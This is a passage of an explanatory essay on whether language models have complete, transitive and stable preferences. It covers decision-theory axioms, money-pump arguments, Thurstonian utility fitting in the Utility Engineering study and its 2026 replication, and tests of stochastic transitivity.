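# Whether language models have stable, transitive preferences, and whether their self-reports of rationality can be trusted

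## What it means for a language model to have preferences and to be rational

A large language model is a computer program that developers train to predict how a text continues and, in most products, train further to act as an assistant. People often ask these models to compare things, such as which of two essays is better, which flight to book, or which of two harms is worse. The model usually picks one. If asked how it chooses, it usually describes that too, often saying that it weighs the options and decides consistently. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have begun to study whether the choices are consistent in the way that decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, requires of a rational agent, and whether the descriptions are true.

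Language models tend to describe themselves in flattering terms. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a questionnaire about decision-making style that psychologists had written for people. Every model they measured rated itself as more rational than humans. These models were of the GPT-4o generation or older, and a questionnaire is weak evidence because its items may have been in the training data. Most of the models also rated themselves as avoidant, dependent and spontaneous deciders, which looks more like a habit of agreeing with questionnaire items than like self-knowledge. But in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) found a similar tendency in a number-guessing game, where most of the 28 models tested played as if AI opponents reason further than people do.

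In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user's tastes and asked for prices on that user's behalf. If a model answers that the user would pay at most 300 dollars for one flight and 250 for another, it should also answer that, at equal list prices, the second flight would need a 50-dollar discount to be as attractive as the first. The two methods gave different results for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, even after repeated answers were averaged.

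That result does not directly refute the questionnaire answers. It comes from different models, the tastes belong to an imagined user, and agreement in dollars is a stricter test than ranking the flights without contradiction, so a model could fail the price test and still have a consistent ranking. To decide what would refute the answers, we need to define what a choice is for a language model, what consistency requires, and how strong a claim like "I am a rational agent" is.

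### From token probabilities to choices

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Suppose a question ends by asking for "A" or "B", and the model puts a probability of 0.7 on "A" and 0.3 on "B". Ask it a hundred times in fresh conversations and it will answer A about seventy times. A single answer is one draw. The more basic fact is the 0.7, the choice probability, and a researcher who asks once and writes down "the model prefers A" has thrown most of it away. (Developers can set the software to take the likeliest token every time. The answers then look firm, though the model's probabilities have not changed.)

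Researchers can estimate a model's choice probability by asking the same question repeatedly or, if they have access to the model's token probabilities, read it directly. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) read it from the probabilities on the first token of each answer for five models. They acknowledge that they assume this number represents the model's preference. The first token comes before any written reasoning, and models that reason at length before answering sometimes choose differently.

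A preference here means a tendency to choose one option over another. By the simplest convention, a model prefers A to B if it picks A more than half the time. This definition implies nothing about feeling or consciousness, but philosophers disagree about whether a preference is more than a tendency to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes three positions. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind, so a machine without a mind has none, even if it behaves as if it had them. Behaviourists hold that a preference is just a pattern of choices. Functionalists identify a preference by the role it plays in producing behaviour, and on that view machines can have preferences. The tests of ordering described below need only the behaviourist definition.

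### Orderings and utility functions

The two main conditions for rational preferences are completeness and transitivity. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The simplest violation of transitivity is a preference cycle, in which the chooser prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

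A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers for ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the basic theorem that, for any finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Transitivity must cover ties too, so a chooser who considers A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, must also consider A at least as good as C.

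The proof gives each option A a score u(A), the number of options in the set, including A itself, that the chooser ranks no higher than A. If the chooser ranks A at least as high as B, then by transitivity every option counted for B is also counted for A, so u(A) is at least as large as u(B). If the chooser strictly prefers A to B, then A is counted in its own score but not in B's, so u(A) is larger. Completeness ensures that the chooser ranks every pair, so the scores never order a pair that the chooser leaves unranked. Conversely, preferences that follow numerical scores must be complete, because any two numbers can be compared. They also can't form a cycle, because that would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself.

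These utilities show only the order in which the options are preferred. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 give three options the same ranking as scores of 1, 10 and 1,000, so the scores don't show how much better one option is than the next.

Both conditions are more demanding than they look. A person may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. This violates completeness, but many philosophers see nothing irrational in it. If preferences are just choices, however, and the chooser must choose, completeness is guaranteed. Much of the work on language models uses forced choice, where the model must name one of two options and cannot decline or call them equal. A complete set of answers from such a test is a product of the format and is not evidence that the model had a preference about every pair.

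Preferences can fail to be transitive even when each comparison seems sensible on its own. Someone might prefer car A to car B for its speed, B to C for its safety, and C to A for its looks, and these preferences form a cycle. Some philosophers accept such cases. Another, John Broome, replies that how good a fully described option is cannot depend on what it is compared with, so transitivity is part of the meaning of "better".

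Indifference is not always transitive. If each cup of coffee in a long row has one more grain of sugar than the last, a drinker who can't taste a single grain may be indifferent between neighboring cups but still clearly prefer the first cup to the thousandth. Counting a language model's near-even choice probabilities as ties can produce the same pattern, even when its strict preferences contain no cycle.

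A single answer also cannot reveal a cycle in a model's preferences. Wasson and colleagues imagine a model that helps to select military targets. It judges that making onlookers witness deaths is worse than wrecking an ally's tanks, that wrecking the tanks is worse than destroying a religious site, and that destroying the site is worse than making onlookers witness deaths. The model could give a respectable moral justification for each answer, but no ranking by wrongness is consistent with all three. Fluent explanations are therefore poor evidence that a model's preferences are transitive.

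### What gambles add

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how preferences over gambles with known probabilities can turn a simple ranking of outcomes into a scale with meaningful distances. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose we adjust the odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until you are indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok, and this happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. If we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, Bangkok's utility equals the lottery's expected utility, which is the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their chances, or 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. If we instead set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

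For this to work across all gambles, von Neumann and Morgenstern needed two axioms beyond completeness and transitivity. Under continuity, for any option ranked between a better and a worse one, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good as the middle one. So however bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it can be worth taking. Under independence, mixing the same third gamble, in the same proportion, into two others does not change their ranking. Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the chooser acts as if maximising expected utility. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalises the theorem in the proof checker Lean, so a computer has verified the steps.

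Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. In a version of the economist Maurice Allais's puzzle, one of a hundred numbered tickets decides the prize. People first choose between 2,400 dollars for certain and a gamble that pays 2,500 dollars on 33 tickets, 2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many take the certain sum. They then choose between a gamble that pays 2,400 dollars on 34 tickets and one that pays 2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest, and many of the same people pick the 2,500-dollar gamble. The two choices differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay, which is 2,400 dollars in the first choice and nothing in the second. Within each choice, those tickets pay the same under both options, so by independence they should not affect which option a person prefers.

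Such a pattern can be interpreted in more than one way. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methodological study with an application to language models, points out that the Allais choices are usually read as violating independence. On the philosopher Isaac Levi's reading, they satisfy independence but violate the ordering assumption. Choices between pairs of options do not establish which reading is correct. So a report that a model "violates expected utility" may have no bearing on whether its preferences over guaranteed outcomes are cyclic, and a model that ranks guaranteed outcomes consistently may still handle gambles incoherently.

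### The money pump

The standard objection to cyclic preferences is that they can cost the chooser money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar for any swap to something it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. It then has A again and 3 dollars less.

| Trade | Why the agent accepts | Holding afterwards | Total paid |
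|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | It prefers C to A | C | 1 dollar |
| C for B | It prefers B to C | B | 2 dollars |
| B for A | It prefers A to B | A | 3 dollars |

The agent ends with what it had at the start, less 3 dollars, and the trader can begin again. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of a new professor who bribes a dean three times, at 20 dollars each, to swap his contract for another. After the third swap, he has his original contract back and is 60 dollars poorer.

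The argument depends on two conditions that a language model may not meet. It must be possible to combine the options with money or something else the agent values, and the agent must be willing to give up something more for each swap it prefers, however much it has already given up. A stamp collector easily meets both conditions. A model that picks between two moral vignettes has no money, and a researcher has to establish separately that it would give anything up to get the option it picks.

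The oldest objection is that a sensible agent would foresee the trades. Suppose the agent above knows the whole schedule, and that a refusal ends the dealing. Reasoning backward from the last trade, it sees that if it ever holds B, it will pay to get A back. Accepting the middle trade would therefore leave it with A and 3 dollars down, while refusing would leave it with C and only 1 dollar down. It prefers C to A, so it refuses. The money pump therefore ends after one trade, which gave the agent something it prefers to what it had.

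Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, accepted that foresight stops the standard pump and designed another that gets round it by having the exploiter persist. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, returned to the problem twenty years later. The cleanest version puts the payment up front. The agent holds A and knows that up to three offers will come:

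1. Pay 1 dollar to keep A and end the dealing.
2. If it refuses that, swap A for B, free, and end the dealing.
3. If it refuses that too, swap A for C, free.

The agent could keep A for free by refusing every offer. But it can predict that it would accept the swap for C, because it prefers C to A, and that it would therefore accept B when offered, because it prefers B to C. The opening offer thus amounts to a choice between A minus a dollar and B, so the agent's foresight leads it to pay as long as its preference for A over B is worth more than a dollar. Gustafsson also shows that this reasoning needs only a weak assumption about the agent's trust in its own later choices, because the agent pays at once and never has to predict how it would behave after a mistake.

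Another objection is that nobody will ever make these offers, so the cycle does no harm. Gustafsson replies that rationality should not depend on luck. If preferences would force an agent to waste money in some possible situation, they are at fault whether or not that situation arises. That seems right as a point about what "rational" means, but it is much less useful for judging whether a cycle matters in practice. Gustafsson says explicitly that the argument does not try to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. Whether a trader can really use a cycle to take all of a deployed model's money remains an empirical question.

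The foresight debate also applies differently to language models. A model that receives each offer in a fresh conversation cannot see the earlier trades or anticipate the later ones, so it must judge each swap alone. This makes the simple three-trade money pump easier to run, but it also weakens the charge of irrationality, since an agent can lose money to someone who merely knows more.

The objection most relevant to experiments concerns what counts as an option. A contributor to *a confusion about preference orderings*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, considers an agent that is content to go from A to B to C and back to A forever. If the agent likes that history of the world, then it is ranking whole histories rather than A, B and C. That ranking may contain no cycle, in which case even paying for every lap is rational by the orthodox standard. But this defence works for any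 agent, because with fine enough distinctions between outcomes, no sequence of choices counts as inconsistent. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference.

Every test of a language model's preferences has to decide which differences make two options distinct. For nearly all purposes, an option's place in a list doesn't matter, so hardly anyone would treat "A, listed first" and "A, listed second" as different options. If they were different, a model whose choice changed when the order was reversed would not be inconsistent. Changes of wording and context are harder to judge, because some of them do change what the options are.

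### Four claims in one sentence

When a language model describes itself as a rational agent, the description can include at least four claims: that its choices are ordered, that the order is stable, that the order guides what it does, and that it knows all this about itself. Any of the first three can be true while another is false.

To test whether a model's preferences are ordered, a researcher collects its choices over many pairs of options and checks whether one ranking fits them. Even a program that always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet would pass, since its choices are complete and transitive and it has a utility function. Wasson and colleagues therefore treat transitive structure as necessary but not sufficient for crediting a model with weighing moral values, since a process with no moral content could generate the same ranking. *Revealed Rationality* (2026),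 which develops axiom-based tests for models, notes that an agent can satisfy every axiom of subjective expected utility, the theory that lets agents supply their own probabilities, and still have terrible beliefs and goals. An agent can also give the answer marked correct on one question while its choices elsewhere contradict one another, which is why *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* scores answers against a key separately from scoring them for coherence.

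To test whether a model's preferences are stable, a researcher has to repeat the whole exercise with something irrelevant changed. Consider a model that always picks the option listed first. If the researcher lists A before B, B before C and A before C, the answers form a consistent ranking with A on top. If the researcher reverses each pair, they form an equally consistent ranking with C on top. Real models can come close to this. Wasson and colleagues compared 30 sets of moral choices under both presentation orders. In 26 of them, changing only the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations where no ranking existed. Those models answered without written reasoning, so the result may not hold for models that reason first. Still, it shows that a consistent ranking from a single format is not evidence of a lasting preference.

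The claim that preferences guide action raises a distinction from economics between stated preferences, which a chooser reports when asked, and revealed preferences, which its choices in concrete situations imply. In people the two often differ, because survey answers drift towards ideals and what sounds good. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models, treating the principles a model endorses in answer to a general question as stated preferences and its decisions in detailed scenarios as revealed ones. The paper expects a gap because models learn from human text, including its inconsistencies. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier comparisons that found substantial divergence between the two.

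Even a choice in a detailed scenario is usually just an answer to a question, with nothing at stake for the model. A different experiment is needed to test whether the preferred outcome works as an incentive, so that the model puts in more effort or gives something up to bring it about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between measured utilities and behaviour across a range of recent models, though not the most expensive ones.

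A researcher can test the accuracy of a model's self-knowledge only by comparing its description of itself with its record of choices. The description may be a report from a speaker with special access to its own workings, or it may be verbal behaviour like any other answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction for people. For a language model, the second reading is the safer starting point, because the same next-token process produces both the description and the choices, and the training text contains many people calling themselves reasonable. An accurate self-report also need not describe a rational model. If a model fails the stability test, "My answer depends on which option you list first" would be a true self-report, and more useful than a claim of consistency.

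## How preferences are elicited and turned into a utility function

To check whether one ranking fits a model's choices, a researcher needs thousands of choices and a way to handle the randomness in them. Several later studies use the method from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The team asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. They found that a single ranking fits the choices of more capable models better, and they concluded that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Other researchers have reproduced the good fit, but it is much harder to justify inferring a value system from it.

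### From outcomes to choice probabilities

The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, each a short sentence describing an event. In some, the model receives a kayak or becomes a fry cook at McDonald's. In others, an asteroid devastates the Earth, global poverty falls by 10%, or Japan grants citizenship to a selection of AIs. The researchers showed a model two outcomes at a time and described both as observations about the state of the world. They then asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

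This is a forced choice, and the model does not receive the option it picks. Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as mainly one of stated preference.

Because outcomes are worded as observations, the score a model gives one depends on what the model already assumes. A model that believed cancer had been cured, for example, might give a low score to news of a cure. In a later version of their paper, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that this makes utilities from different models less than perfectly comparable, though they saw little distortion in practice.

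The researchers put each pair of outcomes to the model 20 times, ten times with each outcome listed first. An outcome's estimated choice probability is the share of the 20 answers in which the model picks it. If a model picks a kayak over a coffee mug nine times in ten when the kayak is listed first, and seven times in ten when it is listed second, the estimate for the kayak is 16/20, or 0.8. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate, since a true probability of 0.7 can easily come out as 0.6 or 0.8. In their preliminary tests, however, taking more samples barely changed the fitted utilities.

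Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and asking about each pair 20 times would take about 2.5 million answers per model. The team used 8,965 pairs, about 7%, and chose most of them adaptively. They first had the model compare each outcome with two others picked at random, and fitted an initial set of scores. In each later round, they asked the model about pairs whose scores were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, then fitted the scores again.

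Pairs of outcomes with similar utilities are the most informative. A model's choice between a kayak and an asteroid strike is easy to predict, so it adds little information, while a choice between a kayak and a horse helps to place both on the utility scale. The team reports that choosing close pairs gave more accurate utilities than using the same number of random pairs.

### The Thurstonian model

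The team then turned the choice probabilities into scores using a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In this model, each time the chooser considers an outcome x, the utility of x is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The draws for different outcomes are independent, and the chooser picks the outcome with the higher draw.

The difference between two such draws also follows a bell curve. Its mean is μ(x) − μ(y) and its variance is σ²(x) + σ²(y). The chooser picks x when the difference is above zero, so

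P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5. The variances sum to 1, whose square root is 1, so the probability is Φ(1), or about 0.84. If the means are equal, the probability is Φ(0), or 0.5. If each variance is 2 instead of 0.5, the same gap of 1 gives Φ(0.5), or about 0.69, because noisier utilities make the choice less reliable.

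A computer fits the model by adjusting the means and variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible. With 500 outcomes, this means estimating 1,000 numbers from 8,965 pairs. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every mean, or if you double every mean and every standard deviation.

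The formula gives x a probability above one half exactly when x has the higher mean. The fitted means therefore put the outcomes in a single order with no cycles, whatever the data, even if the choices were made by coin flips. If the model's actual choices contain a cycle, the fit must get at least one of those pairs wrong. So the only evidence of transitivity is how well the fitted utilities predict the model's choices, since utilities can be fitted to any data.

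The formula constrains the choice probabilities as well as the order of the options. With variances of 0.5, if A's mean is 1 above B's and B's is 1 above C's, the chooser should pick A over C with probability Φ(2), or about 0.98. If it picked A over B 84% of the time, B over C 84% and A over C only 60%, its choices would contain no cycle but would still fit the formula badly.

The distance between two means depends on how reliably the model picks one outcome over the other. In the Cardiff and Bangkok example, the distance between two holidays came instead from the gambles a person would accept. A large distance here need not mean a large difference in value, because someone who always takes 11 dollars over 10 is as reliable as someone who always takes a million over 10.

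### What the 23 models did

Eighteen of the 23 models had openly available weights. The other five were proprietary and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. All 23 are now old. Mazeika and colleagues plot their results against each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, so the trends they describe in terms of "scale" are trends in general capability.

They first measured how decisive the models were, using the average share of answers that went to the favoured outcome of each pair. More capable models were more decisive, which the team took as a sign of growing completeness, while noting that decisive answers can still be inconsistent with each other. They then sampled sets of three outcomes and counted how many formed a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The rate of cycles fell steeply as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation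 of −0.79 on a logarithmic scale, and they report that it dropped below 1% for the largest models.

As a baseline, a model that answered by coin flip would produce cycles in one triad in four on average. A triad contains three pairs with two possible answers each, so there are eight patterns of answers, and two of them are cycles, one in each direction.

The fit also improved with capability. The February 2025 version reports this as a falling prediction error. The NeurIPS version reports how accurately the fitted utilities predict choices on pairs left out of the fitting, which is easier to interpret. A prediction is correct if the model more often chose the outcome with the higher mean utility. The NeurIPS version also adds a simulated chooser that answers at random.

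| Measure | Random chooser | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers for the favoured outcome | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Held-out pairs predicted correctly | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Triads that form a cycle | about 33% | about 2.5% |

The 58.7% is about what a fair coin would produce, because 20 flips rarely split evenly and the more frequent side averages about 59%. I converted the cycle rates from the published logarithms.

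The random chooser's 33% is above the expected 25%, perhaps because of how the analysis treats tied pairs. GPT-4o's 2.5% is about a tenth of the chance rate, but it does not fit well with the claim, repeated in the later version, that the rate is below 1% for the largest models.

More capable models may look more coherent partly because they follow the instructions better, even if their values are no different. A very small model that misreads the question, or answers "A" whatever the options are, will look random or indifferent. The models were also all chat models, so we can't tell from the trend whether the ranking comes from the original training text or from the later training as an assistant.

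The team then tested gambles, some with stated odds, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. For others, such as those that depended on the result of a coming election, the model had to judge the odds itself. The researchers treated each gamble as one more outcome, measured its utility from the model's choices, and compared that with the expected utility of its prizes. If winning nothing has a utility of −1 and winning 100 dollars has a utility of 1, the even gamble should have a utility of 0, and a measured utility of −0.3 would be an error of 0.3. In the February 2025 version of the paper, models with higher MMLU scores tended to have smaller average errors, with a correlation of −0.91 for stated odds and −0.77 for unstated ones.

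The more capable models came closer to expected utility, but this is a fairly loose test. Anyone who prefers 100 dollars to nothing should value a gamble between the two at more than nothing and less than 100 dollars, and that alone keeps the error modest. A cautious chooser that scores every gamble slightly too low could have the same average error as one that follows expected utility with some noise. A small average error is also compatible with the Allais pattern, which requires only two particular choices.

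Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes on some of the open models. A linear probe here predicts an outcome's fitted utility from a weighted sum of the model's internal activations as it processes the outcome's description. The probe's predictions of choices were near chance for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but almost as accurate as the fitted utilities for one with 70 billion. The larger model's activations therefore contain information about the utilities, but the probe does not show that the model uses this information to choose. A model that had only learned how good or bad events sound to people would contain much the same information.

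### Most of the comparisons are easy

Almost any chooser that understands the sentences will rank the asteroid strike, the kayak and a gift of 500,000 dollars in the same order. Cycles are likely only among outcomes that the chooser values about equally, and three outcomes drawn at random from such a varied list are seldom that close in value.

Suppose a Thurstonian chooser compares three outcomes, answering once about each pair. Each outcome's utility has a fixed mean and a variance of 0.5, and the three means are evenly spaced.

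| Gap between neighbouring means | Chance of picking the better of two neighbours | Chance that the three answers form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 24.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 15.6% |
| 1 | 84% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 98% | 0.05% |

Every row uses the same chooser, but its cycle rate ranges from almost what random answers would produce to about one in 2,000, depending only on which outcomes the researcher picks. Taking the majority of 20 answers lowers all of these rates, but they still depend on the outcomes in the same way.

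A chooser can also have a low cycle rate without having preferences between many of the outcomes. For example, a chooser might only be able to sort the 500 outcomes into five equal grades, from terrible to wonderful. It always picks the outcome with the better grade and chooses at random between outcomes in the same grade. Three random outcomes share a grade about 4% of the time, and a quarter of those triads are cyclic. A triad that spans two or more grades can't be cyclic, because at least one of its outcomes either beats both of the others or loses to both. The overall cycle rate is therefore just under 1%. A fitted utility would correctly predict every pair that spans two grades and half of the remaining pairs, or about 90% of all pairs.

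Those figures are close to those of the best models in the study. GPT-4o may well rank outcomes more finely than five grades, but neither its cycle rate nor its 92% accuracy proves it. Because 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triads, even a 1% cycle rate leaves about 207,000 cycles for a trader to look for.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a harder test of transitivity. It fits a simpler Thurstonian model, with the same variance for every item, to 12,500 comparisons among 500 concepts. It then samples only triples that are adjacent in the fitted ranking, where noise and real cycles are both most likely. Separating the two takes further statistical work. Some researchers design sets of options specifically to provoke cycles.

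### Averaging over the two orders

Mazeika and colleagues pool the two presentation orders before fitting anything, which removes position bias from their data. One could object that this also removes evidence of inconsistency. In an appendix to the NeurIPS version, they argue that always picking "A" is how a model expresses indifference when the format gives it no other way to do so.

In the paper's best example, GPT-4o was offered 3,000 dollars or a car and answered "A" in both orders, so it took whichever came first. At 10,000 dollars it took the money in both orders, and at 1,000 it took the car in both. The position effect appeared only where the two offers were close in value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a similar effect on close pairs but strongly favoured "B".

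Averaging over both orders is a reasonable defence against position bias, up to a point. A model that always answers "A" gets a choice probability of 0.5 for every pair, so pure position bias does not create a ranking. But averaging can hide a reversal. If a model picks x every time x is listed first and four times in ten when x is listed second, the average is 0.7 and the fit treats x as moderately preferred, even though the model chose the other outcome more often in the second order.

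The team's broader evidence is that, across many models, utilities fitted to averaged answers predict held-out choices much better than utilities fitted without averaging. But averaging would improve the fit even if the models were biased rather than indifferent, because the Thurstonian formula has no term for position, so any position effect counts as error. The car example is more persuasive, though it cannot separate true indifference from a weak preference that the bias overrides. A method that merges the orders at the start also could not have detected the order-dependent moral rankings that Wasson and colleagues reported.

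### A replication in 2026

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, repeats the elicitation before testing whether the preferred outcomes work as incentives. It uses seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and replaces the mixed list of outcomes with four separate domains. In three domains the outcomes are lives saved, such as 60 giant pandas or 1,000 Buddhists, and in the fourth they are political proposals.

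The researchers presented each pair of outcomes in both orders and recorded the model's most likely answer each time. An outcome could therefore win in both orders, in one or in neither, and the distances between utilities come from the pattern of wins across many pairs. The researchers left 5% of the pairs out of the fitting and used them to test the utility function's predictions.

| Domain | Outcomes | Mean held-out accuracy | Range across the seven models |
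|---|---|---|---|
| Religions | 168 | 0.986 | 0.976 to 1.000 |
| Animal species | 156 | 0.937 | 0.916 to 0.959 |
| Countries | 150 | 0.934 | 0.891 to 0.952 |
| Policies | 136 | 0.921 | 0.889 to 0.958 |

The mean fit over all 28 combinations of model and domain was 0.944, and Zhou and Ackerman report that the preferences also passed checks of transitivity. The good fit therefore extends beyond GPT-4o's generation of models and the original list of outcomes.

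However, in the three domains about lives, a rule of picking the larger number would probably predict a large share of the choices. Within a single religion, species or country, the fitted utility almost always rose with the number saved, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. For every model, the three best outcomes in the religion domain each save 1,000 people and the three worst each save one, while in the country domain the three best each save 60 and the three worst each save one. Preferring to save more lives is consistent and sensible, but it is little evidence of how a model weighs different things against each other.

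The animals are more interesting because species can outweigh number. All seven models ranked saving 60 humans first and saving a cockroach among their bottom three, and Qwen3.6 Plus ranked even 60 cockroaches near the bottom. The policies have no such numerical scale, and their score of 0.921 is still high. But some policy pairs are easy, since most of the models ranked a total ban on abortion among the three worst proposals and several ranked a larger child tax credit among the three best. Zhou and Ackerman fitted each domain separately, so their results do not test whether a model can rank lives against policies.

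### What a good fit is evidence of

Mazeika and colleagues rightly stress that random answers about a large set of outcomes are extremely unlikely to fit a utility function well. But few people who doubt that models have values think the answers are random. The more serious alternative is that something other than values makes the answers orderly.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) make this objection in *Incoherent Values?*, noting that philosophers often consider utility representations easy to obtain because a great many patterns of choice allow one. They think preferences should instead be judged by whether they belong to a set of values that carries over to new cases, which they test by making options gradually better or worse.

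Held-out accuracy tests the fitted utilities on new pairs of outcomes, not on new outcomes. Each of the 500 outcomes appears in an average of about 36 fitted comparisons, so both outcomes in a held-out pair already have scores. Accurate predictions therefore show that the model's answers about a given outcome, such as one involving a kayak, are consistent with one another. The fit can't predict how the model would rank a new outcome, such as one involving a canoe, because it estimates each outcome's score separately and doesn't explain why one scores higher than another.

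Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models grow more alike as the models become more capable, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. The coherence of these utilities may have the same source, since a model that had learned how people usually rate events would produce coherent utilities similar to those of other models. The team replies that this would still matter, because a utility function has more structure than a simple bias and can support behaviour that maximises it. Whether models behave this way has to be tested separately, and Zhou and Ackerman's results on incentives give a reason to doubt it.

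Utility functions also represent some values badly. The NeurIPS version acknowledges that a strict moral rule, one that no amount of benefit can override, fits a utility function only if some outcomes have infinite value. A model could therefore follow such rules consistently and still be poorly described by its utilities.

The team's most striking results depend on the distances between utilities, which are the least secure part of the fit. They inferred that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the same model may deny such a ranking if asked directly. They calculated this rate by fitting a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N people from each country, then finding the number of people from each country at which the two utilities are equal.

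The logarithm turns modest differences in utility into large ratios. If two countries share a slope of a = 0.5 and their values of b differ by 0.35, the exchange rate is e^(0.35/0.5), or about 2 to 1. A difference of 1.15 makes it about 10 to 1. If each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model picks the favored country 64% of the time in the first case and 87% in the second when the numbers saved are equal. So a ratio that sounds like fixed contempt for some lives can come from a model that still picks the other country in about one answer out of eight. A small error in the fit can also change the ratio a lot.

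An exchange rate describes the model only if it stays the same when the model is doing different jobs. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) therefore fits separate utilities for each deployment context, with "no change" always fixed at zero, and compares the rankings and exchange rates across contexts.

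## Testing transitivity when choices are noisy

A noisy chooser with a single ranking can still give cyclic answers. If a language model picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 80% of the time, its tendencies fit the ranking A, B, C. But a researcher who asks each question once will see a cycle about one time in six.

Asking each question only once can also miss a real cycle. If the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A 60% of the time each, its tendencies are cyclic, but one answer to each question will form a cycle only 28% of the time, slightly more often than coin flips would. Researchers therefore test a noisy chooser by checking whether its choice probabilities meet certain conditions. They use several such conditions, and the same model can meet one and fail another.

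### Early counts of cycles

Two studies from 2024 counted cycles without estimating choice probabilities. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) had ten models compare summaries, documents and story events in pairs, then checked sampled sets of five items for cycles. When the models answered directly, between 68% and 97% of the sets had no cycles, depending on the model and task. With random answers, about 12% would have none.

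Asking the models to reason in writing first lowered the share of sets without a cycle in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task, and left it unchanged in the other. Liu and colleagues suspect that the written reasoning applied different standards to different comparisons. But they also found that models with fewer cycles repeated their own answers more reliably, as we would expect if many of the cycles were noise. None of these ten models was trained to reason at length, unlike many current models.

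In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) removed the randomness by making five models always choose the most likely token. The models compared the answer options of exam questions two at a time and scored between 89 and 97 on a transitivity scale where random answers score 59, with GPT-4o scoring lowest. If a model answers immediately, this setting shows which option has a probability above one half, so a cycle can't come from sampling. It doesn't show how far above one half the probability is, so a cycle of three choices with probabilities of 0.51 looks the same as one with probabilities of 0.99.

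The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how disorderly a chooser is. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine someone choosing among shapes numbered 0 to 101 who always prefers the higher number, with one exception. The choices contain one cycle if the exception is that 0 beats 2, but 100 cycles if it is that 0 beats 101. In both cases, reversing that one choice would make the preferences transitive.

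### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

The most lenient common condition is weak stochastic transitivity. If a chooser picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must also pick A over C at least half the time. Its majority choices must therefore form a ranking, possibly with ties. I will use "majority cycle" to mean a violation in which each option beats the next, and the last beats the first, more than half the time.

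Strong stochastic transitivity also requires that, given the same two majorities, the chooser picks A over C at least as often as it picks A over B, and at least as often as B over C. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on random choice, explains that this follows if every option has a position on one scale and only the distance between two positions affects how reliably the chooser tells them apart. A and C are then at least as far apart as either neighbouring pair. In the Bradley–Terry model, for example, the probability of picking x over y is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is x's score minus y's. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chooser picks A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, and A over C 88% of the time.

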